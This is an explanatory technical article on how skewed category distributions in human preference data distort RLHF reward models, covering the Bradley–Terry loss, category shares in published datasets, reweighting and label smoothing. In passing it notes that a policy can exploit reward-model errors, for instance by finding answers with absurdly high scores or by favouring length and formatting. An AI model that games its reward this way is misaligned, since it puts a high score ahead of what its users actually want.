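# How long-tailed category distributions distort reward models trained for RLHF

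## Reward models, preference data and long-tailed categories

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these judgments. The reward model gives any answer a numerical score, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

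Preference judgments are usually long-tailed: in most collections, a few kinds of request, such as general questions in English, supply most of the data, while many others, such as shell scripting or conversation in Polish, each supply very little. The reward model still has to score answers to every kind of request, and its scores steer the language model as much in rare cases as in common ones. How much harm the imbalance does depends on what the reward model learns from its training loss and on how uneven the data are.

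### The stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Many later systems use variations of the same procedure, which starts with prompts, the requests that the model must answer. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers trying out earlier models in a web interface, and its hired labelers wrote the rest. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from any one user. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate labelers' example answers to about 13,000 prompts, to produce a starting model.

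The team then collected preference data by showing labelers four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts and having them rank the answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Each comparison records a prompt, two answers, and which answer the labeler preferred. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert points out that every answer may be wrong, even the preferred one, and that a model can still learn from a careful label.

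Ouyang's team built the reward model by removing the fine-tuned model's final layer, which produces words, and training the rest to output a single number when given a prompt and an answer.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, answers prompts from another set of about 31,000, and the reward model scores each answer. The proximal policy optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for departing from the starting model limits how much the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers can then repeat the process with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers.

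The prompts in the preference data therefore determine what the reward model learns about, while those in the reinforcement-learning stage determine where its scores shape the policy. The two mixes can differ. InstructGPT's reward-model prompts included some written by labelers, but its reinforcement-learning prompts came only from customers.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Let x be a prompt, y_w the answer that the labeler preferred, y_l the other answer, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and originally had nothing to do with language, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

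P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability. The training loss is the average over all N comparisons:

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If a prompt asks for a summary of a lease and the reward model scores the labeler's preferred summary 1.8 and the other 0.6, the probability it assigns to the labeler's choice is σ(1.8 − 0.6) ≈ 0.77 and the loss is about 0.26. If the labeler had preferred the other summary, the same scores would give a probability of 0.23 and a loss of 1.46. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The gradient that raises the preferred summary's score relative to the other's has a size of one minus the probability, so for this pair it is 0.23 if the reward model ranks the summaries correctly and 0.77 if it ranks them incorrectly.

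The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to the lease prompt does not change it. Comparisons between answers to one prompt therefore do not determine the general level of scores for that prompt. Whole categories can end up with different average scores, called a reward offset, without any change in which answer to a prompt ranks first. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of InstructGPT's rewards by a constant so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero, but a single constant for the whole data set does not correct offsets between categories.

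The average also contains a set of weights that nobody chose explicitly. If category c supplies n_c of the N comparisons, and L_c is the mean loss inside it, then

L = Σ (n_c / N) L_c.

A category with 2% of the comparisons gets 2% of the weight in the total loss. Lowering its mean loss by 0.10 lowers the total by 0.002, the same reduction as lowering the mean loss of a category with 46% of the comparisons by a little over 0.004. A small weight does not by itself mean a poor fit, because a reward model flexible enough to fit every category at once faces no trade-off between them. The weights matter when the model cannot fit them all and has to fit some less well.

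When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. The team instead processed each prompt's comparisons as a single unit and divided their summed loss by the number of comparisons. A prompt with nine ranked answers then counts for no more than a prompt with four, so each category's weight in the loss follows its share of prompts. In a loss that averages over all comparisons, the nine-answer prompt would count six times as much.

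Scoring an answer with a single number is also an assumption, and similar assumptions fail in some cases. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site's leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per language model. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts, so a predicted 70% win rate becomes 76%, probably because people judge near-copies on the few details where they differ. Preference data for reward models also mix near-copies (two samples from one policy) with answers from unrelated models, so a single scale might misfit there too. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because a leaderboard scores a model across many prompts,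 while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt.

### Head, tail and two measures of skew

A category is a group of prompts that share a task (such as summarisation), a topic (tax law) or a language (Polish). The head is the few categories that supply most of the comparisons, and the tail is the many categories that supply only a few each, though there is no agreed cutoff between the two.

Two measures of skew are the ratio of the largest category to the smallest and the share of the data in the largest few categories. They can give very different impressions of the same dataset, as they do for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The paper released 40,476 human-labelled comparisons in four subsets: General (18,638), Code (8,857), Multilingual (8,063) and STEM, meaning science, technology, engineering and mathematics (4,918). The largest subset is 3.8 times the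 size of the smallest, and the largest two hold 68% of the data.

Splitting Code into its 14 programming languages and Multilingual into its 13 natural languages leaves the comparisons unchanged but makes Bash the smallest category, with 1.0% of the Code subset, or roughly 89 comparisons. The ratio of the largest category to the smallest rises from 3.8 to about 210, but the share of the two largest categories (General and STEM, after the split) falls to 58%.

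Splitting categories more finely never raises the share of the largest k categories, because any k fine categories sit inside at most k coarse ones. Splitting can move the ratio in either direction. Splitting small categories raises it, while splitting General into fifty equal topics would leave STEM as the largest category and bring the ratio back down to about 56. A figure for skew therefore means little without the category scheme that produced it.

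Chatbot Arena's data look extremely skewed when categorized by language but nearly flat when categorized by topic. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports more than a hundred languages, with English at 77%, Chinese at 5% and every other language below 2%. The same paper finds 600 topic clusters that form a very long tail with hardly any head, since the largest holds only about 1% of the data.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts a later release of 135,634 Arena votes into three nested levels of 8, 53 and 400 categories. The average category holds about 17,000 votes at the top level, 2,600 at the middle and 340 at the bottom. The researchers chose 400 as a compromise, because finer clusters describe their prompts more specifically but contain fewer votes, which widens the margins of error. The boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. A language model generated the initial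 higher-level groupings, and the researchers then reassigned 13% of the clusters and added a tenth of the higher-level categories by hand.

A raw count can also overstate how much information the data holds about a category, because near-identical prompts add much less than different ones. The same votes include 205 near-identical prompts that ask how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and more than a thousand that consist only of a greeting. The two answers to a greeting often barely differed, but visitors still picked a winner 79% of the time, and Jung and colleagues interpret these choices as mostly arbitrary.

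Each prompt has a task, a topic and a language. A dataset can seem to cover each of these dimensions adequately and still contain very few prompts that combine two rare values, such as an uncommon topic in an uncommon language. Tables that list one dimension at a time do not show this gap.

### Category shares in real preference data

Good figures are scarce. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and the largest recent human-labelled sets are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. What the leading laboratories train on today is unknown. The measurements below come from two developers' own reports and a handful of public data sets.

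The oldest example is the InstructGPT table, which gives shares of prompts by use. Contractors labelled 45.6% of the reward-model prompts as generation (writing a story, for example), 12.4% as open question answering and 11.2% as brainstorming. The smallest shares were question answering about a supplied text, at 2.6%, and extraction, at 1.9%. The data were also more than 96% English. The skew is strong, but the data come from early users of a product that predates ChatGPT.

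Meta's preference data for Llama 3 is even more skewed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the human comparisons Meta collected internally were 82.0% general English, 6.9% coding, 5.9% reasoning and tool use, and 5.2% multilingual. Counting comparisons rather than conversations raises the general English share somewhat, because annotators compared answers at each turn and general English conversations averaged 4.1 turns, against 1.6 for reasoning and tool use. If comparisons are proportional to turns, general English still makes up about 70% of conversations.

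In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of five public preference data sets into twelve task categories. They also built a rebalanced mixture, UltraMix, from the five. Developers mostly use these sets for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but the records have the same form as reward-model training data: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Not all the preferences come from people; in UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 scored the answers.

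In the table, the ratio compares the largest and smallest named categories and leaves out any catch-all "other".

| Data | Source | Named categories | Largest | Smallest | Ratio | Largest three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT reward-model prompts | Ouyang and colleagues | 9 | generation, 45.6% | extraction, 1.9% | 24 | 69% |
| Llama 3 human comparisons | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 4 | general English, 82.0% | multilingual, 5.2% | 16 | 95% |
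| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 4 | general, 46.0% | STEM, 12.2% | 3.8 | 88% |
| TuluDPO | Djuhera and colleagues | 11 | information seeking, 38.3% | role playing, 1.5% | 26 | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Djuhera and colleagues | 11 | information seeking, 49.1% | role playing, 1.5% | 33 | 72% |
| ORPO | Djuhera and colleagues | 11 | information seeking, 37.6% | editing, 1.2% | 31 | 75% |
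| HelpSteer2 | Djuhera and colleagues | 11 | information seeking, 50.8% | data analysis, 1.7% | 30 | 66% |

The field has no standard threshold for strong skew, but if a ratio of ten serves as a rough line, every set here except HelpSteer3-Preference is strongly skewed. The last column can't be used to compare sets with four categories to sets with eleven, because three out of four categories will hold nearly everything. The fifth set that Djuhera's team labelled, Code-Preference-Pairs, consists entirely of coding, so it has missing categories rather than a tail.

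The language-model labels deserve some caution. For TuluDPO, the full breakdown lists 38.3% information seeking and 16.7% mathematics, but another table in the same paper lists 48.6% and 5.3%. The full breakdown is probably correct, since it matches the paper's text. TuluDPO is strongly skewed in both tables.

The category imbalance in HelpSteer3-Preference is mild by design. Wang and colleagues drew the prompts by stratified sampling, which fixes how many come from each group, and recruited specialists for every subset except General: people with degrees in the subject for STEM, software engineers for Code, and fluent speakers for Multilingual. The shares used in training differ slightly from those in the release because Wang and colleagues leave comparisons without an overall preference out of reward-model training. Such ties are the most common verdict in the Multilingual subset, while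 a clear preference is the most common in the other subsets, so the effective share of Multilingual is presumably below its nominal 19.9%.

Most of these collections are far more skewed by language than by task. The public sets that Djuhera's team labelled are 96 to 99% English, except TuluDPO, where about 12% of the samples are in other languages, mainly French and German. If language and task were independent in TuluDPO, non-English brainstorming would make up about 0.25% of its 272,898 pairs, or roughly 700.

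A rare category's share of a dataset is also a poor guide to how much data it has. Role playing is 1.5% of TuluDPO, or about 4,100 pairs, while data analysis is 1.7% of HelpSteer2, or about 180 prompts. A reward model could be trained on plenty of role-playing pairs from TuluDPO, yet that category, the dataset's rarest, could still have almost no weight in the loss. With HelpSteer2, the shortage itself is the problem. We call the first problem interference, which is error in one category that comes from parameters fitted mainly to another. We call the second scarcity error, which comes from having too few comparisons to estimate a category's preferences at all.

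The data are skewed partly because of who supplies the prompts. Programming accounts for about 30% of the Arena prompts, which Jung and colleagues attribute to an over-representation of software developers and AI practitioners among the site's visitors. Money and scheduling also play a part. Specialist annotators are harder to find than generalists, and Lambert reports that developers have to book work in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

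### What category skew is easily confused with

Suppose that four in five annotators prefer gently worded medical answers and one in five prefers blunt ones. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly will score the gentle answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39 points, and the ranking will not reflect the minority's preference. This happens even if medical prompts make up half the data, and collecting more comparisons from the same annotators will not change it. More comparisons would help in a rare category where all the annotators agree.

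Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models generalize to new labelers. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen labelers, slightly below the 72.4% on labelers from the training groups. The experiment did not compare accuracy on extraction prompts with accuracy on story prompts, so it is not evidence that reward models are accurate on rare categories.

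The two problems often occur together. On Arena, the person who votes also writes the prompt, and users' habits differ widely. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) describes one active user whose questions fall into 4 topics, mostly history and government, and another whose questions cover more than 20. A rare topic on Arena may therefore reflect the taste of a few people. In HelpSteer3-Preference, categories are also tied to annotators, because one company supplied the annotators for the Multilingual subset and another supplied those for the remaining subsets. When the Multilingual verdicts turned out more hedged, Wang's team could not tell whether the annotators or easier prompts were responsible.

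**Heavy-tailed reward errors.** Statisticians also use "tail" for the extreme values of a quantity. A reward model's error is heavy-tailed if very large errors are rare but still more probable than they would be under any exponentially falling curve. The concern is that a policy will then find the odd answer with an absurdly high score. Heavy-tailed errors are defined by the size of errors, not the frequency of categories. They can occur even when all categories are equally common in the data, and skewed categories don't necessarily produce them. The largest errors might occur in rare categories, but only measurement could show this.

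**Differences between chosen and rejected answers.** If annotators tend to choose the longer answer, or the one with more headings and bullet points, the reward model can learn to reward length or formatting for its own sake. This imbalance is between the answers within each pair, so it can be just as strong in a data set that covers every category equally.

That last case depends on the difference between a category of prompt and a type of answer. A category describes the prompt x, while an answer type, such as a refusal, a bulleted list or commented code, describes the answer y. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so no comparison sets a Polish prompt against an English one. Comparisons do set a list against a paragraph, or a generic answer that would suit many prompts against one that engages with the details of the prompt.

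The type of answer people prefer can depend on the category. Wang and colleagues told their Code annotators to consider whether the code had sufficient comments, and told their Multilingual annotators to mark down answers in the wrong language. A reward model that learned a general preference for commented text would have learned something that holds for code but is useless in most other categories. The claim that reward models are less accurate on rare kinds of prompt concerns categories, but showing that they overrate generic answers requires comparisons between a generic answer and a specific one. A table of category shares can't provide those comparisons.

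## How common categories shape the scores given in rare ones

A reward model that scores both code and Polish conversation with the same parameters has to reconcile annotators' preferences in the two categories. The category with more comparisons has more influence on the result, and the gradient of the training loss shows how much more.

### How each category pulls on a shared parameter

Write s_c for category c's share of the comparisons, n_c / N, so that the average loss is L = Σ s_c L_c, as before. Gradient descent changes each parameter θ in the direction that lowers L. For the Bradley–Terry loss that direction is

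−∂L/∂θ = Σ s_c · mean_c[(1 − p) · ∂(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/∂θ].

Here mean_c averages over the comparisons in category c, and p is the probability the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. So a category's effect on θ depends on its share, how wrong the model still is on its comparisons, and how strongly θ affects the score difference.

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the same gradient for reward models trained on several preference data sets at once. They expect a model trained on a simple mixture to drift towards the largest data set and towards the hardest comparisons, because hard comparisons produce larger gradients.

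The error term partly makes up for a rare category's small share of the data. As the model fits the common categories, their errors shrink, or cancel where annotators disagree with one another, and the rare categories gain relative influence. But training settles where the updates from common and rare categories balance, which can happen while the model still fits the rare ones badly.

### One weight for two categories

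Suppose every comparison pairs an answer that has a bulleted list with one that doesn't. Annotators prefer the list in 70% of head comparisons and 20% of tail comparisons, and the head supplies 95% of the data. The reward model has a single parameter, w, the number of points it adds to an answer's score for containing a list. It therefore gives the list the same probability of winning, σ(w), in both categories. Category c contributes s_c(q_c − σ(w)) to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to w, where s_c is the category's share of the data and q_c is the proportion of its comparisons in which the list wins.

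Training starts at w = 0, where σ(w) = 0.5. The head pulls upwards with strength 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and the tail pulls downwards with strength 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, so w rises until

0.95(0.70 − σ(w)) + 0.05(0.20 − σ(w)) = 0.

The solution is σ(w) = 0.675, or w ≈ 0.73. The model's error is then 0.475 in the tail and 0.025 in the head. The tail's error is 19 times as large, which exactly offsets the head's 19 times larger share.

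The resulting model favours lists everywhere. It agrees with 70% of head labels, the most any value of w can achieve, but with only 20% of tail labels, where a negative w would agree with 80%. Its mean loss in the head is within 0.002 of the best possible, but its mean loss in the tail is 0.98, worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring every answer equally.

If both categories had equal shares, σ(w) would be 0.45 and w would be about −0.20. The model would then agree with 80% of tail labels and 30% of head labels. w becomes negative once the tail has more than 40% of the total weight. No value of w fits both categories, so changing the shares only changes which one the model gets wrong.

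### A separate weight for each category

Now suppose the model adds w_h points for a list in the head and w_t points for a list in the tail. The best tail weight then satisfies s_t(0.20 − σ(w_t)) = 0. The tail's share, s_t, multiplies the whole expression, so it drops out. With unlimited data, the best weights are log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in the head and log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39 in the tail, whether the tail supplies half the comparisons or one in a thousand.

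This is a simple case of a general result. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters describes the true relationship exactly. For a large set of problems with well-specified models, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even if the model is used on a different mix of inputs from the one in its training data.

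Category shares still affect how fast the error falls. The bound in that paper is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples, and I_S and I_T measure how much an average example from the training mix and the test mix, respectively, reveals about each parameter. For the two-weight model, tested only on the tail, the trace is 1/s_t, which is 20 when the tail's share s_t is 5%. The error therefore depends on the number of tail comparisons, n·s_t, and having too few of them causes scarcity error.

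Most reward models probably fall between these two extremes. They have enough parameters to treat categories differently, but regularisation, which penalises large parameter values or changes, discourages them from doing so. To imitate this, hold the head weight at 0.85, write the tail weight as 0.85 + u, and add a penalty of (0.01/2)u² to the loss. The best correction u then satisfies

s_t(0.20 − σ(0.85 + u)) = 0.01u.

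If the tail has a 5% share, u is about −1.14 and the tail weight is about −0.29, which has the right sign but is well short of −1.39. With a 1% share, u is only about −0.41 and the tail weight is +0.44, so the model scores lists higher in a category where annotators reject them four times in five. The tail weight changes sign at a share of about 2.8%.

The tail weight depends only on the ratio of the tail's share to the penalty. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions would not change it unless developers also reduced the penalty. A short training run has an effect similar to the penalty's. Under plain gradient descent with no penalty, u changes at a rate proportional to the tail's share, so a 1% tail needs five times as many steps as a 5% tail to reach the same weight.

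A skewed category distribution causes interference only if annotators want different things in common and rare categories and something prevents the reward model from scoring the two separately. The model may have too few parameters, a regularization penalty may constrain it, training may be too short, or the prompt may not reveal its category.

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a data set in which the preferred answer depends on a category that the prompt doesn't reveal. They had ChatGPT answer about 13,000 instructions as an expert in each of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Within each domain, they labelled that domain's own answer as preferred to the others. The academic answer to a prompt is therefore preferred to the business answer in one domain, while the business answer to the same prompt is preferred in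 another. A reward model of any size, given only the prompt and the answer, cannot fit both labels. A flexible model could learn to treat Polish prompts differently, however, because the prompt itself shows the language. The researchers assigned their labels by rule, so the data set doesn't show how common such conflicts are among real annotators.

### Why reweighting may do little in a flexible model

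Reweighting replaces each category's share in the loss with a weight the developer chooses. This changes the answer immediately in the one-weight example, but it may change very little in a model that can fit every training comparison.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weighting on image and text classifiers. In one experiment they trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with loss weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data they no longer affected the proportion of test images classified as dogs. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test labels on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

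Loss weights have less effect as the margin m, by which a model scores the correct choice above the other, grows. For large m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight k gives e^(−(m − log k)). Weighting a comparison 20 times as heavily is therefore equivalent to reducing its margin by log 20, or about 3. This reduction matters when margins are around 1 but hardly at all when they are around 100. If every margin is positive, the model can always lower the loss by making all of them larger, so the margins keep growing. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, limits this growth, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect.

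Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a precise version for linear models. If the model can separate the training data perfectly, the weights affect how quickly it approaches the decision boundary but not which boundary it approaches. On any part of the data that it cannot separate, the weights determine the final solution. The data in the 95/5 example cannot be separated, because annotators give opposite labels to comparisons that look identical to the model.

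Two real comparisons are almost never identical, so a large reward model could memorise contradictory labels by using incidental details of each prompt. Importance weights may therefore lose their effect even when labels are noisy. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, their network still fitted the training data, and the weights still had little effect.

Later work disagrees about the cause and the remedy. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result to squared loss and to methods that adjust the weights during training, such as group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. In a linear model, every update is a combination of the training inputs. If there are more parameters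 than examples, only one such combination fits all the examples, so every weighting that achieves a perfect fit produces the same model. The paper proves a similar result for very wide neural networks. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to significantly lower performance on the training data.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, instead blame losses that fall exponentially as the margin grows, as the Bradley–Terry loss does. They propose a loss that falls like 1/m^α, so that weighting an example's loss by k has the same effect as dividing its margin by k^(1/α), however large the margin. On image data sets, their reweighted loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Zhai's negative result does not rule this out, because the polynomial loss never reaches zero, whereas squared loss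 does at a perfect fit.

None of these four papers trained a reward model, and reward models usually train for far fewer passes over their data. Zeng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues each used a single pass. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments with the language model BERT, predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, although developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. Reweighting should therefore still affect a typical reward model, whether it helps or harms, and trials of reweighting are more direct evidence than the theory of fully fitted networks.

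Byrd and Lipton also tried removing images from one class instead of reducing their weight. The network then favoured the larger class, even after long training, and reweighting the loss did not correct this. If reward models behave the same way, category weights would have little effect on one that fits all its comparisons, but a shortage of comparisons in rare categories would still harm it.

### When the fitted reward depends on which answers were sampled

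A reward model can also fail to fit preferences because it gives each answer a single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three people who each rank three answers consistently but whose combined preferences form a cycle. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences.

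Munos's team proved that, given unlimited data, scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss correctly predict each answer's average win rate against the mix of answers in the data. They may not correctly predict its win rate against any particular answer. If the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, changing the mix can change the differences between scores.

In the cycle, sampling A, B and C equally often gives all three the same score. If B makes up half the sampled answers and A and C a quarter each, the best-fitting scores are about 0.17 for A, 0 for B and −0.17 for C. A scores highest because it is often compared with B, and most people prefer A to B. The reward model therefore ranks A above C, although two people in three prefer C. If preferences stay the same but C is the common answer instead, B gets 0.17, C gets 0 and A gets −0.17, which puts A below C.

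Category skew changes how often each prompt appears, whereas the theorem is about the mix of answers to a given prompt. If a reward model can fit each prompt separately, a prompt's frequency only scales that prompt's part of the loss and does not change which scores minimize it, just as the tail's share had no effect in the two-weight model. The theorem therefore does not show that reward models score rare categories less accurately. It does imply that two categories with the same number of comparisons can end up with differently distorted scores if their answers came from different language models.

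As an alternative, Munos and colleagues propose a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its predictions don't depend on the mix of prompts or answers. They acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect fit, its accuracy still depends on how many similar comparisons it was trained on. A preference model would therefore not remove the problem of rare categories.

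### Interference and transfer between preference sources

Shared parameters can also help a rare category, a benefit that machine-learning researchers call transfer. If annotators in the example preferred lists in 60% of tail comparisons instead of 20%, the head's preference would match the tail's, and a weight fitted to all the data would agree with 60% of tail labels, the most that any weight could. A separate weight fitted to only 21 tail comparisons would have the wrong sign about 17% of the time. The penalty that did harm when the categories disagreed would now reduce errors caused by the tail's small sample.

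Zeng's team measured both effects. They used five sources of human comparisons: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless sets, OpenAssistant conversations (OASST1), answers written with the help of a web browser (WebGPT), and summaries. For each of four base models, they trained one reward model per source and another on all five. The table gives the change in pairwise accuracy on each source's test set, in percentage points, when the reward model was trained on all five sources instead of that source alone.

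| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | −2.8 | −4.5 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | −1.6 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +4.9 | −1.6 |

The smallest model lost accuracy on four of the five sources, as one would expect if it had too few parameters to keep conflicting preferences apart. The 7-billion-parameter model gained on three, but the 13-billion-parameter model lost a little on four. The largest losses shrink with size, which partly supports Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that larger models cope better with diverse preferences. The test sets contain about 900 to 2,350 comparisons, so changes of one or two points may be due to chance.

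The 4.9-point gain on WebGPT is harder to dismiss because it appears in both of the larger models. WebGPT was also the smallest source, with 17,106 training comparisons, so data from the other sources could help most there.

Accuracy also doesn't capture all of the interference. Calibration error measures the average gap between the probabilities a reward model predicts and how often it is right. Training on the mixture raised this error at all four sizes, from 0.033 to 0.057 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.028 to 0.056 at 13 billion. The larger models still mostly ranked answers correctly but predicted less reliably how strongly people preferred one to the other.

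Training on a narrow category can also interfere with a reward model's accuracy on general preferences. Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on general preferences, then on comparisons from a single domain. They found two ways to keep it accurate on general preferences during the second stage: using more varied general data in the first stage, and training the model to imitate the preferred answers as well as rank them.

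Neither experiment tests skew directly. Zeng's team resampled each of the five sources to about 40,000 comparisons, so their shares were roughly equal, and the sources differ in their annotators and instructions as well as their tasks. The results show that preference sources can interfere with or help one another even when none dominates. Measuring what skew adds would require lowering a rare category's share by adding more and more comparisons from a common one, while keeping the rare category's own comparisons fixed.

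## Why few comparisons make rewards unreliable

A rare category can get unreliable scores even if no common category interferes with it. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, so a preference estimated from a handful of labels may favour the worse response. The Bradley–Terry loss adds to the problem, because when those few labels are unanimous, minimising it pushes the predicted probability of that preference towards 1.

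### One comparison against a thousand

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, illustrate the problem using three options, which stand for answers to one prompt and have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The reward model is a table with a separate score for each option. The data contain a thousand comparisons of option 1 with option 2, and one comparison of option 1 with option 3.

If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, option 1 beats either of the others with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. With a thousand comparisons, the estimated reward difference between options 1 and 2 has a standard error of about 0.07. The single comparison with option 3 comes out wrong with probability 0.27. If it does, its loss term, −log σ(r₃ − r₁), keeps falling as r₃ rises, so the estimated difference goes to infinity in the wrong direction. If the label is right, the difference goes to infinity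 in the other direction. The ranking is then correct, but the model's predicted probability approaches 1 for a preference that 27% of annotators don't share.

No other comparison in the data involves option 3, so this comparison's tiny weight (1 in 1,001) only slows training, as with the separate tail weight in the bulleted-list example.

More labels help, though gradually. The table assumes the same one-point gap in true reward.

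| Comparisons of the pair | Majority prefers the worse option | Labels are unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 21% |
| 11 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 21 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

With five comparisons, the estimate is still infinite about one time in five. The most likely result is four votes to one for the better option, which gives an estimated difference of log 4 ≈ 1.39 instead of 1. Three votes to two gives 0.41.

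Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about overfitting. For any data set of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards' loss on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large margin. In their construction, each of the n comparisons involves the rare pair with probability 1/n. The probability that the pair appears exactly once is about 0.37, and its label is then wrong with probability 0.27, so the probability of both is about 0.10. A larger data set doesn't help, because the construction makes the pair rarer as n grows. If the mix of comparisons stays fixed, the estimates converge to the true rewards as data accumulate.

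The theorem also requires unbounded scores and training that runs to completion. With finite scores, one rare pair barely affects the average loss. A pair that supplies a thousandth of the comparisons raises the average loss by 0.1 only if its estimated score difference reaches nearly 140 points in the wrong direction. Rare pairs could therefore explain the overfitting developers see in practice only if there are very many of them. Zhu and colleagues say that the probability of an arbitrarily large loss approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

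### Letting uncertain labels fade

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, the difference between two options' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the example, option 1 has about +462 net wins, option 2 has about −462, and option 3 has either +1 or −1, depending on its single label. Option 1 therefore ranks first in either case. The scores are still inaccurate, because option 3 scores far above option 2 although the two are equally good.

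Iterative Data Smoothing trains for longer but softens the labels as it goes. Every comparison starts with a label of 1 for the annotator's choice, and each pass through the data has two steps:

1. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the current labels, with step size α.
2. Replace each label y with (1 − β)y + βp, where p is the probability that the updated model gives to the annotator's choice.

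Suppose β is 0.7 and, after the first pass, the model gives the annotator's choice in a rare pair a probability of 0.55. The label drops from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685. If the model's probability is 0.60 after the second pass, the label drops to about 0.63. With that label, training stops pushing the two scores apart once they differ by about half a point, because the gradient vanishes there. If the model already predicts a comparison with probability 0.95 after the first pass, the label drops only to 0.965.

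The rarer a pair is, the more its label fades towards 0.5. If a pair supplies a fraction f of the comparisons, its score difference changes at a rate of roughly αf, while its label changes at a rate of β. When αf is much larger than β, the scores settle near the observed win rate before the label has changed much. When αf is much smaller than β, the label fades first and the two scores stay nearly equal.

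Developers also have to stop this process early, because Zhu and colleagues prove that running it to convergence gives every option the same reward, however many comparisons there are. They devised a second version whose possible end points include the true rewards, but it overfitted and did worse in preliminary experiments.

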